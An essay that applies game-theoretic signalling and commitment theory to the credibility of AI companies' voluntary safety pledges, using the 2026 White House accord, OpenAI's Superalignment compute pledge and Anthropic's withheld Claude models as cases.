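# Credibility of company commitments as instruments of public AI policy

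## What makes a company's promise believable

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Governments have used such promises to get artificial intelligence (AI) companies to test their models, secure them and let outsiders check them where no binding rule applied. The practice is prominent in the United States, where Congress has not agreed on federal rules for the most advanced systems. Several companies made commitments in 2023 under President Biden, and the White House's text of them, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. In September 2026 President Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, obtained a new set. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the new set as a stopgap.

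On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that, under the newer accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models, and to hire an external auditor, by 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The pledge on board oversight is worded more loosely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

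A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the company to keep it. Many Americans start out doubtful. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. There are two possible reasons to believe a promise, and either can hold without the other. The first is that making the promise may show that the company is serious, because an unserious company would not have made it. The second is that keeping the promise may still be in the company's interest when the time comes, whatever it first intended.

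AI companies make such promises in three main forms. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises to a government, as they did at the White House in 2023 and 2026. In a one-to-one testing agreement, a developer arranges for a government body to examine its models, often before release. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. These forms can overlap. For example, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme that the White House reviewed with four companies in August 2026, under which each may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before public release.

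### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make just as easily whether or not it is sincere, and can abandon without penalty. The economists Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such statements can still inform people. They imagine a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If an able Sally would be bored in an easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in a demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim to be able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if, and only if, it is true.

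A safety promise looks more like the second case. A careless AI company wants officials to think it careful just as much as a careful one does. But their interests need not conflict completely, since a company may also suffer if officials misjudge it badly. Farrell and Rabin summarise a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Talk can then convey rough information, which becomes less precise the more the speaker gains from exaggerating. By that reasoning, a government might learn from a loosely worded pledge that a company is not among the most reckless in the industry, but little more.

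To learn more, the government needs a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which analyses how employers judge applicants whose productivity they cannot observe. In the paper's main example, members of one group are worth 1 to an employer and members of another are worth 2. Education does not affect productivity, but reaching level *y* costs the more productive group *y*/2 and the less productive group *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group will forgo education if 1 is more than 2 − *y*\*, which holds when *y*\* is above 1. The more productive group will study to level *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, which holds when *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants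 correctly, and employers find their beliefs confirmed.

A signal of good faith separates serious AI companies from unserious ones when the trust it earns is worth more than the signal costs a serious company and less than it costs an unserious one. This is Spence's separating condition, put in these terms. Suppose the trust of officials and customers is worth 100 to any AI company, and a signal costs a serious company 60 and an unserious one 140. The serious company gains 40 by sending it, while the unserious one would lose 40 and so doesn't. If the signal costs both companies 60, both send it and observers can't tell them apart. The same happens if the costs are 60 and 80, because both companies still profit. A signal can also stop working when trust becomes more valuable. If trust were worth 150, the unserious company would send the signal too, even at a cost of 140.

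Under this condition, the credibility of the December promise depends more on the auditor's powers than on the auditor's fee. The fee would be much the same for a careful company and a careless one. Free access to internal records, with a right to publish the findings, would cost the careless company far more because there would be more to find. A promise only to hire an auditor by a certain date is therefore close to the case in which both companies pay 60.

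Costs other than fees and disclosures can also make a promise believable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as those whose sender would suffer political, reputational or monetary losses by backing down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts signalling costs into four types according to when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on later conduct.

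Reputation can sometimes take the place of a costly signal. Spence was writing about job applicants, who are numerous and seldom return to the market, so they have little reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. The leading AI companies are few, and they make new promises to the same officials every year or so. Such a company could in principle build a reputation for keeping its word, and then even promises it made without a costly signal would carry some weight. This only works if the people it deals with remember broken promises and act on them.

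### Why a sincere promise can still fail

Even if the signal worked and everyone knows that the company meant its promise, the company may still break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic statement of the problem, is about governments. In one of its examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not build dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that protecting the houses will be sensible once they are standing, so they build them, and the government builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists,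 society would gain from letting everyone use it freely.

The problem in these examples arises without anyone being dishonest or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step and still ends up with the worse outcome, because nothing makes the later decision-maker honour what the earlier one needed people to believe. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that people who know policymakers can go back on today's statements tomorrow may come to discount those statements as cheap talk.

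A company faces the temptation to break a promise once it has received what it wanted in return. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new team, called Superalignment, to work on keeping highly capable AI systems under control. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never delivered the 20%, and that its leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the New Yorker, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely largely on insiders, but they agree that the team received less than the promised 20%.

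It is unclear why OpenAI refused to hand over the chips. It may never have intended to, or it may equally have been sincere in July 2023 and later found that the chips were worth much more in its products. An outsider would have seen the same refusals in either case. The wording of the pledge made the case even harder to judge. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years.

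Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. For example, when two people arrange to meet for dinner, whoever names a restaurant wants to go where the other is going. A self-committing message can still be insincere, as another of their examples shows. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. A hunter who says "I plan to hunt stag" and is believed does best to hunt stag, which brings 9 rather than 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would say the same thing, because rabbits bring 8 if the partner hunts stag and only 7 if the partner hunts rabbits too. The partner therefore can't tell from the message what the speaker intends, though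 Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway.

In game theory, a commitment is a step that changes the later incentives of whoever makes the promise, so that keeping it becomes the better choice. This is a stricter sense than the one in "voluntary commitment". A contract with a penalty clause meets this definition, but a press release does so only if somebody will punish the company for breaking its promise.

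### The keeping condition

How much would the company have to pay? A simple inequality sets out the parts of the answer. A self-interested company keeps its promise when

G < q × (R + T + F)

Here G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, such as an earlier product launch or chips freed for paying customers, and q is the chance that others find out. If they do, the company loses R in business because customers, investors, suppliers or staff trust it less; T from the political reaction, including any new rules; and F in legal penalties. The expected penalty, q(R + T + F), is the company's average loss from breaking the promise, given the chance of being caught.

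The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars. They show how the parts interact and are not estimates for any company.

| Case | G | q | R | T | F | Expected penalty | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, modest loss of business | 300 | 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 1 | about 120 | Breaks the promise |
| Better detection only | 300 | 0.9 | 200 | 100 | 1 | about 271 | Breaks the promise |
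| Heavier loss of business only | 300 | 0.4 | 400 | 100 | 1 | about 200 | Breaks the promise |
| Both changes | 300 | 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 1 | about 451 | Keeps the promise |

Neither a better auditor nor angrier customers would be enough alone, because a breach does the company little harm unless customers are likely to hear of it and care about it. A legal penalty of $1 million hardly matters. In the first case it adds $400,000 to the expected penalty, and the fine would have to exceed $450 million to make the company keep its word if nothing else changed.

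The inequality also shows how time inconsistency arises within a company. Suppose that on the day of the promise G is only 50, because the chips have no better use. The expected penalty is about 120, so the company intends to keep its word and has good reason to. Two years later, demand has soared and G is 300. The penalties have not changed, so the company now does better by breaking the promise. Anyone judging a promise at the signing has to ask how large G might become by the time the promise falls due.

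Vague wording lowers q, the chance that outsiders notice a broken promise. Everyone will be able to see whether the six companies have hired auditors by 31 December, so q is close to 1 for that part of the promise. Whether the auditors then examine anything closely is much harder to observe. In the Superalignment case, outsiders could not measure how OpenAI used its chips, and the shortfall became public because people who knew the team talked to reporters.

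This simplified illustration treats the company as a single calculating actor that makes one decision, assumes that all the penalties follow once a breach is discovered, and ignores that a loss several years away weighs less than a gain today. It also leaves out that companies may keep promises because the people running them think they should. Farrell and Rabin note that people in general seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They cite bargaining experiments in which participants did better than purely self-interested players could in theory, and read this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

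Conviction would go outside the brackets, because someone who is ashamed to break a promise feels that shame even if no one catches them. In the first row of the table, conviction would have to be worth about $180 million to the people making the decision. The experiments involved individuals bargaining in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to a board that answers to investors. The executives who made the promise may also have left by the time it falls due.

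## Four ways a signal can be costly, applied to AI companies

An AI company making a promise has the same difficulty as a government threatening or reassuring another, because the other side knows it has reason to exaggerate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) analyses two ways for leaders to make such statements believable. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, meaning that people at home will punish them if they don't follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, no leader sends either signal and then backs down when challenged, and Fearon found it puzzling that real crises do not always follow this logic. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war.

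Tied hands strengthen the keeping condition because they add to the penalties a company expects if it breaks its word. A sunk cost does not appear in the inequality. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a safety laboratory that has no other use. The spending may show that the company was serious that year, but it gives the company no reason to turn down $300 million from breaking the promise later, because the $50 million is gone either way. A sunk cost can therefore separate sincere companies from insincere ones, but it does not reduce time inconsistency.

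### Quek's four mechanisms

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. The sender incurs a sunk cost at the start, whatever it does next, and a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. Treating these differences separately gives four combinations. The company examples below adapt ones from CSET.

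| | The sender pays whatever it does next | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | Sunk cost: a company builds a model-testing facility that it cannot sell or reuse | Reducible cost: a company invests in models that are easier to inspect, which makes its promised safety tests cheaper later |
| Paid later | Installment cost: a company binds itself to fund years of incident monitoring | Tied hands: a company publicly promises to test every model before release, and loses trust if it skips a test |

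Most real signals combine several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The United States pays a sunk cost to build the base and an installment cost to run it each year. The running costs can be larger. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons at existing European airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of a single base at roughly $260 million a year.

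A reducible cost works by making the promise or threat less costly to carry out. The sender may bear part of the cost in advance, as someone does who packs their bags before threatening to move out. It may prepare in a way that lowers the later cost, such as by building bomb shelters before a war. Or it may gain credit at home for its foresight if what it prepared for happens. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals would not have helped the United States win a war, but it would have made fighting one less costly.

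A reducible cost lowers G, the company's gain from breaking the promise. If promised safety tests would cost $300 million and the company has already bought tools that cut the bill to $220 million, skipping the tests saves it only $220 million, even if nobody would ever catch it. In the first row of the earlier table, where the expected penalty was about $120 million, the company would still gain by breaking its promise, but the tools would close almost half of the gap between G and the penalty.

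Some installment costs are inescapable, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it. Others last only as long as the sender chooses to keep paying, so the signal is itself a promise that the sender might break. Quek concludes that a signal of this kind may need tied hands to support it. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team is an example. OpenAI was to provide the chips over several years and kept control of them throughout, so the pledge was only as believable as OpenAI's willingness to keep providing them. A contract giving an outside institute the right to use the chips, with damages for withholding them, would have tied OpenAI's hands.

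### How people responded in experiments

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 5 and 6 December 2017 with 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to one of three costs: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the cost and could not recover it. In the reducible-cost version, X had paid but would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were as follows.

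| Mechanism | Costless | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more believable when the sender sank the cost or tied its hands, but low costs did not. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal weak resolve, since the sender evidently chose not to incur a higher cost. If the same holds for AI companies, a token safety donation would make a company's commitment no more believable than a plain statement would.

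Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the cost is high. The evidence for installment costs is weak, however. A high-cost installment signal scored higher than a low-cost one, but only 0.35 points higher than a costless one. If the cost had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

Reducible costs were the exception, because even a low one raised the score by almost a full point. Quek conjectures that people find it natural for someone to want their money back. But reducible costs may look so effective partly because their costless version scored so low. All four costless versions describe a threat that costs X nothing, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 in the reducible-cost wording to 4.45 in the tied-hands wording, so wording alone changed the scores by more than a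 high sunk cost did. At the high level, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same.

Quek told participants what the signal cost, whereas an official judging an AI company has to estimate it. The study also measured what people believed about a threat, not how they acted on it. In earlier game experiments by Quek, players facing a threat were just as likely to back down without a sunk-cost signal as with one. However, in another study that Quek cites, members of an elite sample judged costly signals much as the general public did, so officials may respond broadly as Quek's participants did.

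A bigger difference is that X threatened to do something, while an AI company usually promises to hold back from something profitable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider promises of restraint, though still between states, and ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is the power shift problem, in which costs that look large today may look trivial once the sender is much more powerful. Another is the type shift problem, in which the sender's intentions may change because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. An aggressive state could also accept the cost of a signal, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.

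Much of this applies to companies. Executives leave, and a model may turn out to be worth far more than anyone expected when the company made its promise. Patell and Guest expect that it will be hard to tell restrained senders from aggressive ones by costs that only convey information, and they see more promise in costs that change the sender's incentives. That favours tied hands and reducible costs over sunk costs for a company promising restraint. Quek's experiments cannot settle the matter, because X's intentions and power did not change between the threat and the decision. The problem should be milder for companies than for Patell and Guest's states, since the gain from breaking a safety pledge is rarely comparable to dominance over a rival power.

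### The CSET report and the delayed release of Claude

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in the CSET report *Decoding Intentions*. They looked at signals about military AI, at governments' efforts to build democratic values into AI, and at companies releasing large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

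Some of the company examples in *Decoding Intentions* are hard to place in a single category. Fujita (2023), who translated its summary and table into Japanese, reproduces the full list. The list classes publishing internal audit results as a reducible cost, but a company recovers that cost only if the results bring in customers or goodwill. It also classes releasing information about a model's dangerous capabilities as tying hands, which is true only if outsiders can use the information to hold the company to something. The same act can fall into different categories depending on who observes it and how they respond.

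The report's company case contrasts two signals. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card, which describes a model's tests and known risks, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic, a rival founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report treats the delay as the more convincing signal. By waiting, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

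A system card is a weak signal by Spence's test because writing one costs about the same for a careful company and a careless one. Disclosing a model's faults should cost the careless company more, but it can limit that extra cost by choosing which tests to run and which results to publish.

The delay probably was costly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called it "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Anthropic plausibly gave up a large early lead, although Amodei has an interest in saying so and put no figure on the loss. The strength of a signal also depends on what the sender expected to lose at the time. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot, so the decision may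 have looked much cheaper in 2022 than it does now.

Outsiders could hardly see the cost while Anthropic was incurring it. The public does not notice the delay of a product it has never heard of, and most people learned of this one only afterwards, largely from Anthropic's own account. A late signal can still inform its audience, but the sender has had time to choose how to describe it.

It is also hard to tell whether an insincere company would have acted differently. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" as a consideration for any signal of good intentions, meaning how easily someone could send the signal without doing what it is supposed to show. Anthropic did not release Claude in 2022, so the delay was real, but the reason for it would be much easier to fake. A company whose model was unreliable, or which lacked the chips to serve many users, would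 have waited too, and could later have presented the wait as restraint. There is no public evidence that this was Anthropic's situation, but the delay alone cannot rule it out.

The report classified the delay as an installment cost. That classification depends on Anthropic's motive. According to the passage, which the forum user ConstableJelly (2023) quotes, the company absorbed losses it did not mean to recoup through a larger market share, in order to promote better norms in the industry. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because an observer would already have to know Anthropic's motive to classify the signal that was meant to reveal it. If Anthropic expected a reputation for safety to win it customers and staff, it could hope to earn the cost back, and the delay would be closer to a reducible cost. Anthropic could also have ended the delay whenever it liked, and did end it once a competitor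 had released a similar product. At most, then, the delay is evidence that Anthropic would hold back while no rival had done so.

The report caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in an email that the report had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to New York Times reporting cited by Futurism. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. He had a point in signalling terms, since observers have more reason to believe criticism from someone they would normally expect to defend the company.

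Altman then met board members one by one to try to have Toner replaced, according to a New Yorker account that The Decoder summarises. A source told the magazine that the members compared notes and found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned less than five days later, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and Toner left the board. Fortune (2024) reported that she accused him of repeated dishonesty in an interview the following May. The disagreement over the report was one of several factors in the dismissal, and it does not affect whether the report interpreted Anthropic's delay correctly.

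### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model again, this time publicly. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, Anthropic explained that it had not made the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. The main concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the initial partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

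Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales of its best technology before it released a public model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which is a sunk cost once paid, and up to $100 million in usage credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it pays only the expense of running the model. It charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output, so it could still earn something from the partners once their credits ran out.

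The lost sales may also have been smaller than they seem. According to Quartz (2026), when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to suspend access through ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until supply caught up with demand. If Anthropic was equally short of computing power in April, it could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview anyway.

Outsiders could see far more of this decision than of the one in 2022. Anthropic announced it at once, in a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document without selling the model. The partners could also try the model themselves, so a company with a mediocre model would have struggled to send the same signal. This let the partners check how skilled the model was, but they had no comparable way to check why Anthropic had held it back.

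Critics seized on that gap. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, and that two months later the company added guardrails and put the model on sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* adds that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

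If withholding a model advertises it, the signal may stop distinguishing serious companies from unserious ones. Publicity adds to the reward for sending the signal, and a large enough reward leads an unserious company to send even a costly one, as in the earlier illustration. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also raises the possibility that a signal's meaning changes as people respond to perverse incentives. If calling a model "too dangerous to release" reliably brings headlines, later announcements of that kind will deserve less belief than the first.

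The marketing argument is weaker than it sounds, however. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor. The rise in valuation does not show that withholding the model was profitable, because an ordinary release would have displayed the same abilities and also brought in revenue. Judging whether the restriction was costly overall would require comparing the publicity it generated with the sales it prevented, and nobody outside Anthropic has the figures. Marcus's account is also unclear about what Anthropic released in June, since the company never put an unguarded version on general sale. Anthropic's June system card describes a new model in two forms: Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards and is for trusted partners only.

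Anthropic has kept to this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that, in December 2026, only vetted organisations can use the current unguarded version, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards. Anthropic forgoes some cybersecurity and biology business for as long as it does this, and the arrangement no longer attracts the attention it did in April, so the restriction is unlikely to have been only a publicity stunt.

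Self-interest could also explain why Anthropic keeps its unguarded model from the public, since a company that cared only about avoiding government orders would do the same. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone published a technique that was said to get around Fable's safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers and restored access later. Officials would learn whether a company was cautious or merely afraid of such orders only if the pressure eased, because until then it would behave the same way in either case.

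The restriction also doesn't show how well Anthropic keeps promises, because no promise required it. According to the system card, as quoted in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. Anthropic had removed the central pledge of that policy in February. In April it announced no plans for a commercial release and so set no public conditions for one, which left it free to choose its own release date in June. It could have tied its hands by naming in advance the safeguards that any public version would need and the outside testers who would have to fail to break them. Anyone could then have checked Fable 5 against those conditions on the day it came out.

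## How the costs of a signal differ for companies and governments

A tied-hands signal is credible only if somebody would punish the sender for breaking its word. The theory of costly signals was developed mainly for governments, and most of the evidence for it concerns threats of war. How far it applies to AI companies depends on who would punish them and what they would lose.

| | Government | Company |
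|---|---|---|
| Who can punish it | Voters, legislatures and other states | Customers, investors, staff and business partners |
| What it loses | Office, support for its laws, alliances | Revenue, share price, talent |
| How visible the cost is | Largely public, since budgets, votes and troop movements are hard to hide, though some programmes are secret | Largely private, since few outsiders see what a safety measure costs or what sales it prevents |
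| How easily it can undo the promise | A president can drop a policy alone, but repealing a statute takes a new one | Management can rewrite a policy alone, but changing a contract takes the other side's consent |

A company also answers to the government itself, which can fine it or pass new rules. States have no comparable authority above them.

### Whether voters punish broken promises

An audience cost is the damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment, apart from any damage caused by the policy itself. If a president threatens to defend a country and then does nothing, voters who wanted to defend it would have been angry even if the president had stayed silent. Only the additional anger at the empty threat is an audience cost. Similarly, if an AI model injures people, customers may leave whether or not its developer had promised to test it. Only the additional losses from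 breaking the promise give the developer a new reason to keep it.

Fearon set out the theory of audience costs in 1994, and Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence for it. Americans in the survey read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did, while in another he threatened to send troops and then didn't. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. When asked why they disapproved, 72% pointed to the president saying one thing and doing another. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people.

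A safety promise is usually a promise to hold back, so a later experiment is more relevant to AI companies. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues gave 2,226 Americans a similar story, but in some versions the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. That president received 41% approval, compared with 53% for a president who threatened to intervene and did. The 12-point penalty was smaller than the 22 points a president lost by dropping a threat. The participants may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time".

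The penalty for breaking the promise to stay out also disappeared when the president cited new information and military experts agreed. Approval then rose to 51%, statistically no different from the consistent president's. An AI company can almost always find new information to cite, because its rivals release new models every few months and the science of testing keeps changing.

Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. When Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2021, voters again punished leaders who made empty threats, but did not punish leaders who entered a conflict after promising to stay out (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022).

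Foreign audiences may care more than domestic ones when a government breaks a commitment. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults about an imagined military build-up by China or Japan. Some participants also learned that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Among these participants, the share who would believe China's future commitments was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, an American ally, the difference was only 5 points, which may have been due to chance. But learning of the broken commitment did not measurably reduce participants' willingness to work with either government. A business customer could likewise stop believing a developer's safety pledges and still renew its contract.

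Takei's result suggests that people excuse their own side, which would help a popular company. But in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, Republicans punished Donald Trump as much as Democrats did for making threats and backing down.

Evidence from real crises is much weaker. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats clear enough for anyone to prove they failed to carry them out. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who backs down can also say that the threat didn't cover the opponent's action, or that a response will come later. A company can use the same excuses if its safety policy applies only to "major" releases and the company decides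 which releases are major.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public judges a policy mainly on its substance. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The international relations scholar Albert Wolf similarly notes that Americans largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria. But he thinks audience costs helped bring down Ehud Olmert's government in Israel after the 2006 Lebanon war.

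A further objection is that the opponent may not notice the cost. The theory holds that President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis should have convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy could not back down. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 finding that Khrushchev had not taken American domestic politics seriously into account. The paper's own experiment is evidence against this objection. It asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who threatened to remove an American military base by force and then did nothing. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was about as large for a dictator as for an elected leader, so people seem to expect a public to punish its leader even where it has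 no vote.

The surveys probably overstate audience costs, and the histories probably understate them. Survey participants learn of the broken promise in a few sentences and judge it at once, whereas real voters may never hear of it. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest audience costs would seldom appear in the historical record. The evidence makes some punishment for empty threats likely, but gives much less reason to expect punishment for abandoning a promise of restraint.

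### Who could play the electorate's part

No group has quite the power over an AI company that voters have over a president, whom they can remove all at once and on a known date. Shareholders formally come closest, because they elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. But some founders can outvote all the other shareholders, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Shareholders also profit if breaking a safety promise brings in more money. Patell and Guest see a similar problem with promises between states, since American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when their own country benefits.

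Customers can leave at any time, but each decides alone, mostly on price and quality. Many safety promises also protect people who are not customers and so have no purchases to withdraw.

Staff know more than outsiders about what a company is doing, and the best are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, when they helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. However, they used it to bring back a chief executive, not to enforce a commitment, and many had a financial stake in the company. Critics do try to get staff to pay attention to whether companies keep their safety promises. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a summary that argues employees and recruits should treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI developer, on the grounds that its leaders have quietly retreated from safety commitments.

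A company's business partners resemble a state's allies. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that allies can enforce a state's promise to a third country only if their support matters to the state, they could credibly withdraw it, and they would dislike the state breaking its promise. A cloud provider's support matters to an AI developer, but the provider may welcome a broken commitment if it has invested in the developer or earns more when the developer releases models quickly.

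A company would face something like an election only if several of these groups reacted to the same breach at once. They are most likely to do so when the breach is public and easy to understand, such as releasing a model without a promised test.

### Why reassuring people costs more than threatening them

Yoder argues that it is harder to look harmless when giving a reassurance than to look determined when making a threat. A government that really means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it won't back down. But a peaceful government that cuts its army to reassure a neighbour also leaves itself more exposed to other countries. Yoder finds similar drawbacks in most of the reassuring signals that scholars have proposed, including arms control and contributions to international institutions, though how often governments use each kind of signal remains an empirical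 question.

An AI company faces this problem when it promises to hold back a model. Even the most careful company loses sales during a delay, and its rivals gain time to catch up. If the cost is high enough, sincere companies will not send the signal either. Suppose, as before, that trust is worth 100 to any company, and that a six-month delay would cost a careful company 110 and a careless one 190. Neither will delay, because even the careful company would lose 10. Less expensive signals, such as publishing a safety policy, don't solve this, because a careless company can send them too.

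A promise about procedure burdens an honest company less than a promise of restraint. A careful developer that agrees to let outside testers examine every model before release, and to pay damages if it doesn't, bears only the expense of the tests and a short delay. It may still hesitate to sign, because it cannot foresee every emergency in which it might want to release a model quickly.

Yoder also finds that reassurance suffers from the power shift problem. A rising state has reason to behave well for now even if it plans to stop later, and so does an AI company that officials can still regulate. One remedy Yoder mentions is for the other side to impose limited containment whatever the sender does, so that a hostile sender has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. The equivalent for AI would be basic oversight of every developer, including those that had made generous promises.

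### When safety also sells

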